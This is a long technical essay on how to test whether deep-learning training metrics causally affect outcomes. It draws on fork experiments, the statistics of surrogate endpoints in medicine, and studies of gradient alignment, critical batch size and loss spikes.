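The effect of an intervention can depend on when it happens, as it does with weight decay. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and varied when weight decay was on. On CIFAR-10, a network with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5%. Stopping weight decay after 100 epochs made no measurable difference. Starting it at epoch 50 left the error at about 7%, even though it was then on for three quarters of training.

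They also switched weight decay on for only 50 epochs at a time. Compared with no weight decay, this raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when the window began at epoch 0, 1.39 at epoch 25 and 0.24 at epoch 50.

Suppose a researcher forks such a run at epoch 100 and switches off weight decay on one branch. The weight norm changes considerably, so the manipulation check passes, but test accuracy stays the same. The researcher could fairly conclude that weight decay does little for the rest of the run, but not that it is useless or that the weight norm never matters.

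In these experiments, each step of weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which fell by 3% every epoch and was about a fifth of its starting value by epoch 50. Each step was therefore weaker in the later windows. But Golatkar and colleagues found that networks with weight decay from epoch 50 to 100 ended with a *smaller* weight norm than those with it from epoch 0 to 50, and still did worse on the test. A weaker effect on the final norm therefore can't explain why the later windows failed. The comparison also counts against the idea that a small norm at the end of training is what makes a network generalise.

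The effect of data augmentation depended much less on timing. Applying it for 50 epochs had roughly the same effect at any point in training, although in networks without batch normalisation the middle epochs mattered most. A late fork would therefore badly underestimate the effect of weight decay but estimate the effect of augmentation more accurately.

It can also matter when the researcher measures the metric. Golatkar and colleagues tracked the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss. The trace's highest value during training correlated with final accuracy at 0.92, but its final value correlated at only 0.29. Networks that had passed through regions of higher curvature did better, which goes against the usual view that flat minima generalize better. However, the networks also differed in the timing of weight decay, which could have raised both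 the peak and the accuracy.

An early fork isn't always the right one either. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* tested a version of the optimiser Muon that averages past gradients over both a short and a long period. Runs that switched to this version at step 1,000 reached the target loss at step 2,635, compared with step 2,655 for runs that switched at step 700. In exploratory runs, using it from the start did harm.

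If the timing of an effect is unknown, it is best to fork at several points, including some near the start. Branches drift apart fastest after early forks, so those forks need the most seeds.

### Direction and size

Forks can show which of two settings is better, but it is harder to use them to measure how much better. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* uses forks only to determine directions and rankings. It takes all effect sizes from runs trained from scratch with several seeds, because readings from single forks had once overstated an effect about fivefold.

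The paper gives several reasons for this rule. A single pair of branches reflects the chance features of one run, with no other seeds to average them out. A short measurement window exaggerates temporary effects, and the result depends on where the window is placed. Because the branches are identical up to the fork, their difference is a biased estimate of what the change would do over a whole run.

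These are good reasons not to take an effect size from one short fork, but they don't apply equally to all forks. Running more seeds reduces the influence of chance, and a longer horizon gives temporary effects time to fade. The bias exists only when we want the effect of using a setting for a whole run, not the effect of changing it from the fork point on.

One prediction from forks in the same paper was accurate to within 3%. The researchers forked a single run at step 700, varied the average age of the gradients in the optimiser's memory from 15 to 42 steps, and compared the losses at around step 2,650. An average age of 30 was best. But in eight-seed runs with a simpler version of the training recipe, an age of about 42 gave a loss 0.00138 lower than an age of 30. So the researchers went back to the original recipe and trained eight seeds from scratch at the longer age. The loss rose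 by 0.00687, compared with the 0.00708 predicted from the forks.

The forks therefore measured the effect well for their own recipe but gave the wrong sign for the other one. The researchers suspect that a longer memory is redundant in the original recipe, which already averages the weights over recent steps before each late evaluation. This is a guess, because the two recipes also differ in other ways. The forecast may also have been accurate partly because these forks ran for nearly 2,000 steps, almost to the end of training.

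All of this concerns an optimiser setting. A fork that tests a metric has the same problems with size and may also have off-target effects.

### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues classify the ways an experiment on large models can go wrong by four kinds of validity, taken from the social sciences. Fork experiments meet only some of these well.

Statistical validity asks whether the estimate is reliable given a finite, noisy sample. With forks this mostly comes down to having enough seeds.

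An estimate has internal validity if it reflects a causal effect. This is the greatest strength of forks, because the branches differ only in the intervention. The branches also have separate weights, so what happens on one can't affect the other. König and colleagues point out that such interference is a problem for experiments inside a single run, such as training on some documents and not on others, because every document changes the weights that process all the rest.

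Construct validity asks whether the treatment and the outcome in the experiment are really the ones in the research question. A fork that tests a metric can fail here in three places. The penalty or projection stands in for a change to the metric alone, which it never quite is. The loss after 500 steps may stand in for the loss at the end of training. And continuing from a checkpoint may stand in for retraining from the start. If a is the change applied throughout training and a′ is the same change applied from the checkpoint on, the experiment measures τ(a′, y; ψ), and it answers the question about retraining only if

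τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ).

König and colleagues give an example where this kind of substitution fails. To study how much private data a language model leaks, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that data for several epochs, because pretraining a new one costs too much. But in pretraining a model usually sees each document once and tends to forget the early ones, whereas repeated passes increase memorisation. The fine-tuning experiments therefore overestimate the leakage. Running more seeds wouldn't fix this, because the experiments correctly measure the effect of fine-tuning, while the researchers wanted to know the effect of pretraining.

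External validity means that a genuine effect carries over to the training recipe people care about, such as one with a larger model or different data. The change of sign between the two Muon recipes is a failure of external validity. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models can't show by themselves whether their results hold at a larger scale, so someone has to check at that scale. If the outcome is an ability that small models lack entirely, forking small models can't answer the question at all.

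### When to train from scratch

A fork can test the claim that lowering the weight norm from a checkpoint onward will improve that run, but testing whether networks trained with a low weight norm generalise better requires whole runs, especially if the metric could have its effect before the earliest fork point. Training from scratch is also necessary when the intervention can't start at a checkpoint, as with a new initialisation or vocabulary, or when a decision depends on the size of an effect over all of training. Different results from forks at different points are another reason to train from scratch, since none of the forks shows what the change does when it is present throughout.

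Retraining from step 0 also can't substitute for a fork. A team that wants to know whether to change a setting now, halfway through a run, should fork the run, because retraining would measure the effect of using the new setting from the start.

When there isn't enough compute to test every idea in a full run, forks can help choose which ideas to test. This works for ranking changes that act late in training or steadily throughout it. It would screen out any change that acts as early as weight decay did, so a candidate that could plausibly act early deserves a full run even if a late fork showed no effect. The full runs should use new seeds, because the best candidate's lead in the forks is probably partly luck.

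## Testing a metric across many interventions

A fork tests one way of moving a metric. Even if the outcome changes with it, another intervention may move the same metric by a different route and leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse. Medical researchers have struggled with this problem for decades when using surrogate endpoints, which serve much the same purpose as training metrics. Trials that wait for patients to relapse or die take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, and that they hope will predict the result patients care about.

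### Surrogate endpoints

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so in effect every participant had already passed the manipulation check. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

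The trial doesn't show that every way of suppressing extra beats kills. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to people with heart conditions the trial hadn't studied. Similarly, a metric that fails under one intervention may still work under others.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. The main condition, in the notation used for runs, is

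P(Y | M, T) = P(Y | M),

where T records whether a run received the intervention. Once we know a run's metric, knowing whether it received the intervention tells us nothing more about its outcome. A drug with a lethal side effect fails this condition, because it kills more patients than placebo does among those with the same number of extra beats.

A metric can meet the condition without affecting the outcome at all. Let T be 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, let U be the luck of the seed, and suppose that

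M = T + U

Y = T + U.

The condition holds perfectly because M and Y are always equal, but an intervention that moved only M would not change Y, since M doesn't appear in the equation for Y. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing cases that happen to share a surrogate value differs from controlling the surrogate experimentally.

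The most troubling possibility is the surrogate paradox, which *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. A harmful off-target effect is an obvious cause, but the paradox can arise without one. Suppose an intervention raises a metric by 2 in half of all runs, and in those runs each unit of the metric lowers the score by 1. In the other half, each unit would raise the score by 3, but the intervention doesn't change the metric. On average, the intervention raises the metric by 1, and a unit of the metric raises the score by 1. Yet the intervention lowers the average score by 1, because it raises the metric only in the runs where a higher value lowers the score.

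*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggests asking about any surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome directly? Could confounding explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Could the people whose surrogate changes under treatment be different from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? All three questions apply to training runs. For instance, SAM lowered sharpness but made generalisation worse in some of Wen and colleagues' small networks.

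An intervention can also improve the average outcome while harming many individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example that satisfies Prentice's condition. In it, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never hurts anyone, yet the treatment harms 23.5% of the population even as the share of good outcomes rises by 3 percentage points.

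### Correlation across treatment effects

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two correlations that people often confuse. The first is between patients' surrogate values and their outcomes. The second is between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. In training, the first is a correlation across runs and the second is a correlation across interventions.

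A metric can predict outcomes well across individuals but fail to predict how an intervention will change those outcomes. For example, drugs given before breast cancer surgery sometimes eliminate the tumour. Across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest. But a treatment's effect on how often tumours disappeared barely predicted its effect on those later events. The trial-level R², the usual measure of how well one effect predicts the other, was 0.03.

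To compute it, let aᵢ be the effect of intervention i on the metric and bᵢ its effect on the outcome. Then

R² = Cov(a, b)² / (Var(a) × Var(b)),

with the covariance and variances taken across interventions. R² is 1 if the effects lie exactly on a sloping line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Since squaring removes the sign, one also has to check that the line slopes the right way.

Some surrogates do pass this test. In eight trials of a treatment given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, relapse-free survival predicted overall survival well across patients (a correlation of 0.90), and the treatment's effect on relapse-free survival predicted its effect on overall survival well (an R² of 0.85).

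Buyse and colleagues say that direct effects and confounding can make a surrogate predict patients' outcomes but not the effects of treatments. They think the most important reason, however, is that doctors react to the surrogate. If a tumour remains, they may prescribe more aggressive therapy, which can erase the difference in survival between two treatments even when the surrogate is causal. Engineers who lower the learning rate whenever a metric looks bad can similarly erase the difference between two branches of a training run, so both branches should continue without such adjustments.

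A high R² supports the claim that the metric predicts how other interventions will affect the outcome. It doesn't guarantee that the surrogate lies on the causal path, as Buyse and colleagues also note. The results support the claim that the metric drives the outcome only if the interventions also differ enough in their mechanisms that a shared off-target effect is unlikely to explain the high R².

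### Five interventions

A single intervention is a very weak test of whether a metric predicts an outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that almost any variable a treatment affects can be multiplied by a constant so that its average effect equals the effect on the outcome. If an intervention raises a metric by 1 and the outcome by 0.9, the constant is 0.9. A second intervention tests whether the same constant predicts the effect on the outcome from the effect on the metric.

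Here are the effects of five invented interventions.

| Intervention | Effect on metric | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 2.1 |
| C | −1 | −1.0 |
| D | −2 | −1.8 |
| E | 2 | −0.2 |

For A to D, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10 for the metric and 9.45 for the outcome, and the products of the deviations add up to 9.7. So

R² = 9.7² / (10 × 9.45) = 0.996.

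The outcome follows the metric almost perfectly, in both directions, at about 0.97 units of outcome per unit of metric. The fitted line predicts that E will raise the outcome by 1.99. Instead E lowers it by 0.2. With E included, the three sums become 13.2, 9.5 and 9.3, and

R² = 9.3² / (13.2 × 9.5) = 0.69.

Many people would accept an R² of 0.69. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review of cancer studies, used a threshold of 0.6. Of 47 studies that called the time until a cancer worsens a valid surrogate for survival, only 24 met that threshold, and 15 gave no quantitative argument. A team that validated a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, used stricter criteria. According to Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, the team required one of two estimates of R² to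 exceed 0.8, neither to fall below 0.7, and the lower confidence limit to exceed 0.6. Ge and colleagues call such criteria reasonable but arbitrary, since regulators have published none.

Estimates of R² are also unreliable. In simulations with 10 to 30 trials, Ge and colleagues found that the usual estimates were about 0.1 too high on average when the true R² was 0.30, and about 0.25 too low when it was 0.95. Our R² of 0.69 comes from only five interventions, and the standard 95% interval for the corresponding correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.99.

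E shows that an intervention can raise the metric without raising the outcome. Adding more interventions like A to D until R² recovers would be a mistake, because the higher R² would hide this problem without fixing it.

R² also depends on which interventions are in the set. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsens had a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials run when patients had few options for further treatment. A later analysis of 22 trials, after more drugs had become available, found 0.46. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2026) state the underlying assumption that the trials are a random sample from some population, and that the conclusion covers only future trials from that population. Their example covers the COVID-19 vaccine trials that could have taken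 place in 2020 and 2021, but not vaccines that work differently or new variants of the virus. By the same reasoning, a metric that predicted the effects of changes in learning rate and weight decay is still untested for a new architecture.

### Errors that the metric and the outcome share

The effects in the table were exact, but real experiments only estimate them, usually by measuring the metric and the outcome on the same runs. If some seeds improve both, the intervention will seem to improve both when the treated group happens to get more than its share of those seeds.

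Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, analysed this problem for online experiments at Netflix, where short-term measures of engagement stand in for slow ones such as whether subscribers stay. In terms of runs, suppose each intervention has n separate runs, half of them with the intervention and half without, and let ω be the covariance of the metric and the outcome among runs with the same treatment. Then, on average across many interventions,

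covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 4ω/n.

The second term has nothing to do with the interventions. In the made-up laboratory from the discussion of confounding, the metric and the score had a covariance of 1 and variances of 1.25, even though the metric had no effect on the score. Suppose this laboratory tests a hundred interventions that do nothing, on runs whose learning rates still vary. The estimated effects have covariance 4/n and variances 5/n, so they correlate at 0.8 for any n. More runs per intervention bring the estimates closer to zero without weakening the correlation, and more interventions make the false pattern look more certain.

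*Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) simulated sets of ten trials, with 20,000 people per arm, in which screening changed neither the number of late-stage cancers nor the number of deaths. By chance, arms with fewer late-stage cancers also had fewer deaths. A standard regression found a significant relationship between the two estimated effects in 94% of the sets. Weighting the trials by size wouldn't have helped, since they were all the same size.

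When interventions have real but weak effects, the shared error can reverse the sign of the covariance between their estimated effects. In a clickbait example from Bibaut and colleagues, people who click more also buy more, but making headlines more misleading increases clicks and reduces purchases. Suppose the true effects have a covariance of −0.03, and ω is 1. With 40 runs per intervention, the expected covariance of the estimates is −0.03 + 0.1 = +0.07, so the metric wrongly looks good. With 400 runs, it is −0.02. In Netflix experiments, the slope between the estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper when Bibaut and colleagues kept one million users per experiment than when they kept 15 million.

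They describe three corrections. The simplest subtracts 4ω/n, which turns the +0.07 back into −0.03. It removed about 63% of the bias in the Netflix data. This correction requires ω to be known precisely and to be the same in every experiment, which is realistic for a company with millions of users but less so for a laboratory with a few dozen runs.

Another correction, the jackknife, leaves out one user at a time. Applied to forks, it would multiply each seed's change in the metric by the average change in the outcome over the *other* seeds, then average the products, so a seed's noise is never multiplied by itself. This doesn't require equal noise across experiments. Bibaut and colleagues warn that it can require too much computation with huge numbers of users, but the computation is trivial for a few hundred training runs.

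The remaining method rescales the data so that the noise is equally large in all directions, then fits a line by minimising the perpendicular distances to it. In simulations, it was the more precise of the two methods compared when treatments acted only through the surrogate, but it could be badly wrong when they also had direct effects on the outcome. Off-target effects are common in training, so subtraction or the jackknife is safer. Even these recover the metric's effect only if the off-target effects are unrelated to how far each intervention moves the metric. That assumption fails if the interventions that move the metric most also cause the most off-target damage.

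Forking removes random variation from before the fork, but the metric and the outcome can still share errors afterwards, when an unusual sequence of batches shifts both. Comparing pairs of untreated branches with different random seeds would show how large this shared error is. A laboratory with enough seeds can also avoid the shared error by using half of them to measure the intervention's effect on the metric and the other half to measure its effect on the outcome.

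Removing the shared error isn't always worthwhile if the aim is only to choose among candidate metrics. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidates whose true covariances with the outcome are 1.0 and 0.8, and whose shared errors are 1.0 and 0.4. Without a correction, their measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, but the noise from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so getting the order right as often as before would take sixteen times as many experiments. In simulations based on 262 real experiments, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly, and the most aggressive correction 64.3%.

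The uncorrected method works only if metrics that correlate with the outcome across users also tend to have the right treatment effects, as they did in Provenzano's data. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%. With clickbait, the correlation across users and the treatment effect have opposite signs. An uncorrected ranking may therefore be good enough for deciding which metrics to test first, but a claim about how changing a metric affects the outcome needs the correction.

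The best metric also depends on the size of the experiment that will use it. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a metric by the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the *true* effect on the outcome:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the metric),

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects. Take a metric with ρ = 0.9 and three times as much noise as signal. Its quality is 0.9/2 = 0.45. A metric with ρ = 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.2 scores 0.55, so it is the better guide. With fifteen times as many runs, the scores become 0.82 and 0.60 and the order reverses.

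### Using a metric as a training target

Companies already use validated metrics to make decisions. Netflix tested a new proxy metric on 123 past experiments before adopting it, and had computed it for 257 experiments by the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). At Netflix, people propose changes for their own reasons and use the metric to help choose among them. Adding a metric to the training loss puts it under far more pressure, because the optimiser changes the model in whatever way raises the metric most easily.

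A small model shows why the earlier evidence may not carry over. Suppose a network can raise the metric in two ways. Moving a distance x along the useful route raises both the metric and the outcome by x. Moving a distance z along the other route raises the metric by z and lowers the outcome by 0.1z, as E did. The moves add x²/2 and z²/(2k) to the ordinary training loss, so a large k means that the harmful route is cheap. If the metric has weight α in the loss, the optimiser maximises

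α(x + z) − x²/2 − z²/(2k),

which gives x = α and z = kα. The metric rises by (1 + k)α and the outcome changes by (1 − 0.1k)α. At k = 1, the metric rises by 2α and the outcome by 0.9α. At k = 20, the metric rises by 21α and the outcome *falls* by α. Interventions A to D followed the useful route, so even their R² of 0.996 contains no information about k.

Training on the metric is thus a new intervention and may well fall outside the population that Stijven and Gilbert's argument covers. Buyse and colleagues give the same warning about drugs with a new mechanism. The most relevant test is to fork a run, add the metric to the loss at several strengths, and compare the results on an outcome measure that training doesn't use. Several strengths are necessary because training may first exhaust the changes that improve both the metric and the outcome, in which case the outcome improves at low strengths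 and gets worse at high ones. It is also worth trying to build an intervention like E deliberately, before training produces one.

Statistical methods can give some warning of harm before anyone measures the outcome. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the probability that a treatment is harmful in a new study that recorded only the surrogate. The method lets the relationship between surrogate and outcome vary in the new study about as much as it varied among the completed ones. An optimiser can change that relationship more than any earlier intervention did, so the estimated probability of harm is probably too low when the surrogate is a training target.

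American drug regulators accept the breast cancer surrogate with the R² of 0.03, disappearance of the tumour, as grounds for accelerated approval, but they require evidence of long-term benefit before granting full approval. A laboratory could similarly use a training metric to decide which runs to continue, then measure the real outcome before adopting a new recipe.

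## Optimisation metrics tested by changing or branching runs

Some metrics describe the optimiser's behaviour, such as the direction of the gradient or the amount of noise in it. Researchers can often test these metrics during training by altering the updates or branching the run.

### Gradients in steep directions

In a classifier with k classes, the Hessian usually has about k eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. The loss curves steeply in those few directions and is nearly flat in all the others. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient g lies in the steep directions:

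f_top = |g_top|² / |g|²,

where g_top is the part of g in those directions. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and soon rose to nearly 1. As a group, the steep directions also changed little over hundreds of steps.

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in these few directions. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η|g|². If g lies almost entirely in the steep directions, a step that uses only g_top should lower the loss by nearly as much.

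Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by changing the updates partway through training. They measured alignment by

χ_k = |P_k g| / |g|,

where P_k keeps only the part of g in the k steepest directions, so χ_k is the square root of f_top. They trained each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch, until a running average of χ_k exceeded 0.95. Then they switched to one of two modified versions. One kept only the part of each update in the steep directions, and the other kept only the remainder. They recalculated the steep directions at every step.

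The experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer that classified 1,000 sentences as positive or negative. In all three, the training loss stopped falling when only the steep part of each update was kept, and it eventually rose slowly. When the steep part was removed instead, the loss fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though most of each update was gone. At the switch, training accuracy was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty of room to improve.

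A simple example with two weights shows what was wrong with the original argument. The loss is

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²),

which is steep along x and flat along y. At each step, SGD uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random. These average to L, so the extra term acts as noise. With a learning rate of 0.0001, x quickly falls close to 0, but the noise keeps pushing it away again. Suppose x = 0.01 and y = 0.5. The gradient is (1000x, y) = (10, 0.5), and

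χ₁ = 10 / √(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.999.

Nearly all of the gradient points along x, but 0.125 of the remaining loss of 0.175 comes from y.

Gur-Ari and colleagues account for how much a step along x lowers the loss, but not for how much the noise raises it. Once x is fluctuating around 0, with y still at 0.5, their formula predicts that movement along x will lower the loss by about 0.013 per step. The curvature and noise that the formula omits raise it by the same amount, so an optimiser that can move only along x makes no lasting progress. Lasting progress comes only from movement along y, at about 0.000025 per step.

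Song and colleagues also tested the role of noise in real networks. When they switched the digit classifier from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, alignment fell from near 1 to near 0 almost immediately, while the loss continued smoothly. Switching the other way restored the alignment. Across batch sizes from 50 to 5,000, smaller batches gave more alignment but similar loss curves. These results are strong evidence against the original claim because changing the noise changed alignment without any projection, and the loss still did not change with it.

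Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, but at large learning rates it also aligns with the steep directions because it overshoots and bounces from side to side. Keeping only the steep part of each update stopped learning in this setting too, and with SAM, momentum and Adam.

However, the steep part of the update is still useful. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the switch at many checkpoints. When they switched at step 30, updates in the steep directions kept lowering the loss until about step 50. Later switches gave the same results as before. When they removed the steep part and raised the learning rate, the loss at first fell faster than with SGD at the same rate, but training later became unstable. In their runs without the steep part, sharpness kept rising instead of levelling off, which suggests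 that this part of the update helps to limit sharpness.

The effect on test accuracy is less clear. In a preliminary check on the full set of handwritten digits, Song and colleagues found that networks generalised equally well with or without the steep part. Zakarin and Singh mixed the two parts in different proportions. More of the flat part gave a lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from giving relatively more weight to the steep part.

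The result also doesn't rule out training in a small number of directions. Other researchers have trained a small image classifier in 15 directions without losing accuracy. But they used the directions an earlier run had travelled in, and those needn't be the steep ones. In the two-weight example, the path runs mostly along y.

Song and colleagues propose another metric, the effective learning rate in the flat directions, which measures how far the optimiser moves along the flat part of the gradient relative to the size of that part. For the transformer, it averaged 0.01 with plain gradient descent and 2.66 with Adam and momentum, which trained much faster. Higher values also went with faster training in the other settings. But the evidence is a correlation across four optimisers that differ in many ways, so the metric needs the same sort of test as alignment did.

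### Gradient noise scale and critical batch size

A larger batch lets more processors work at once and reduces the number of training steps. Above the critical batch size, however, increasing the batch makes the model worse for the same amount of data. Finding this size by trial and error takes many full runs, so it would help to predict it from a measurement made during a single run.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived such a metric from the effect of a single step. Let G be the true gradient, H the Hessian, and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients from individual examples. A step of size ε with a batch of B examples changes the loss, on average, by

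−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term is the harm done by noise, and it shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG).

ΔL_max is the improvement with no noise, and a batch of size B_noise achieves half of it. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is far smaller than B_noise, but barely helps when it is far larger.

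The Hessian is expensive to compute. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel, leaving the gradient noise scale that people usually measure:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, and the few very large eigenvalues in the classifiers above show how badly it can fail. The derivation also assumes the best possible step size, a loss that is well approximated by a quadratic, and plain SGD, an assumption that training with Adam breaks. It considers only the next step, so it also has the short-horizon problem.

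In the experiments, the noise scale still generally predicted the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for an agent that played the video game Dota. But this is a correlation across very different tasks, and over such a wide range a metric can be wrong by a factor of ten in every case and still correlate strongly. The noise scale was clearly too high for handwritten digits and clearly too low for two models that reconstruct images.

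Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly, by branching the training of OLMo, a family of open language models. From each checkpoint, they started branches with k times the original batch size, for several values of k. They multiplied the learning rate by √k, a common rule for Adam, and trained every branch on 2 billion tokens. They then took the largest k for which the smoothed loss L_k satisfied

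L_k ≤ L_j + 0.01 for every smaller multiple j.

The branches need time to recover because changing the batch size disturbs the optimiser. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that changes the batch size during training, found loss spikes at these changes. It attributes them to Adam's average of squared gradients, which takes several steps to catch up, while the learning rate rises immediately.

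For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size. It followed a similar trend for the smaller model, so a constant factor might have corrected it, but for the larger model the trend was different too.

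For the direct measurement, Merrill and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily and assumed that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will stay level afterwards. Late in training, the loss may fall by less than 0.01 over 2 billion tokens, so a branch that had almost stopped learning could still pass, which would make the critical batch size look too large.

A full run provides a better check. Merrill and colleagues trained a new model with 1 billion parameters, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Pretraining ended at 608 billion tokens, and a final stage of 50 billion lowered the learning rate to zero. Measured in steps at the original batch size, the warm-up run needed

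168 + 335/2 + 155/4 ≈ 374

units, compared with 658 for a run with small batches throughout. This is a saving of 43%.

| Batch size | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| Raised from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Warm-up gave the lowest loss, but the differences after the final stage are all smaller than the standard deviation between seeds in the 300-million-parameter language models discussed earlier. The run with large batches throughout ended with a loss only 0.002 higher than the run with small batches, so the experiment can't show that warm-up was necessary. The run with small batches had the lowest loss on the correct answers to a set of standard test questions. The runs do show that training with batches far above the noise scale can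 reach about the same training loss in many fewer steps.

These experiments test whether the noise scale predicts a good batch size, not whether gradient noise affects the final loss. The noise scale could be a poor guide to batch size even if noise has a large effect on training, because the formula for calculating a batch size from the noise may be wrong for Adam or for a loss with very uneven curvature.

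### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Some spikes disappear within a few steps, while others ruin the run. Because a spike appears while the model trains on particular batches, bad data are an obvious possible cause.

In 2022, Google researchers training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, tested whether particular batches of data were enough to cause loss spikes. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. After a spike, the PaLM team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. They then fed the skipped batches to the model when it was in a different state, and again there was no spike.

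| | Suspect batches | Other batches |
|---|---|---|
| State shortly before the spike | Spike | No spike |
| Different state | No spike | No spike, as in most of training |

If the batches could cause a spike by themselves, they should have caused one the second time too. The result suggests that a spike requires both particular data and a model in a vulnerable state. A stricter test would also restart from the same checkpoint without skipping any batches, to confirm that the spike comes back.

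*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recurring loss spike in the training of a model with 375 billion parameters. When the loss spiked near step 200,520, an automatic monitor restarted the run from the checkpoint at step 200,500. The run failed to get past this stretch more than forty times, until engineers went back to step 200,000. If the model was trained on the same text again after this longer rollback, the text alone can't have caused the spike.

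These restarts can also distort later analyses. In the first phase of training, 69% of the spikes in *K2-Horizon* occurred on branches that the team later discarded, so someone who studied only the final loss curve would miss most of them.

Other evidence also counts against bad data as the whole explanation. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes occurred with several different shuffles of the same dataset and could not be traced to particular examples. Greatly lowering the learning rate prevented the spikes but made the final loss worse. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes in a language model with 300 billion parameters to interactions between the data and the optimiser's state. Its training system skips an update that causes a spike and mixes the same data back in later, which improved the training loss.

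Skipping data may only delay loss spikes, though. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) reproduced spikes in small language models by training them at high learning rates. When they skipped the batches that triggered a spike and restored the earlier optimiser state, another spike came later. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but slowed learning.

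Molybog and colleagues argue that Adam makes the state vulnerable because its updates can become large and almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. They trained models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, and only the two largest were unstable. They blame Adam mainly because it was the only element common to all the very large training runs so far, and they acknowledge that confirming its role would require testing another optimiser in a similar set-up.

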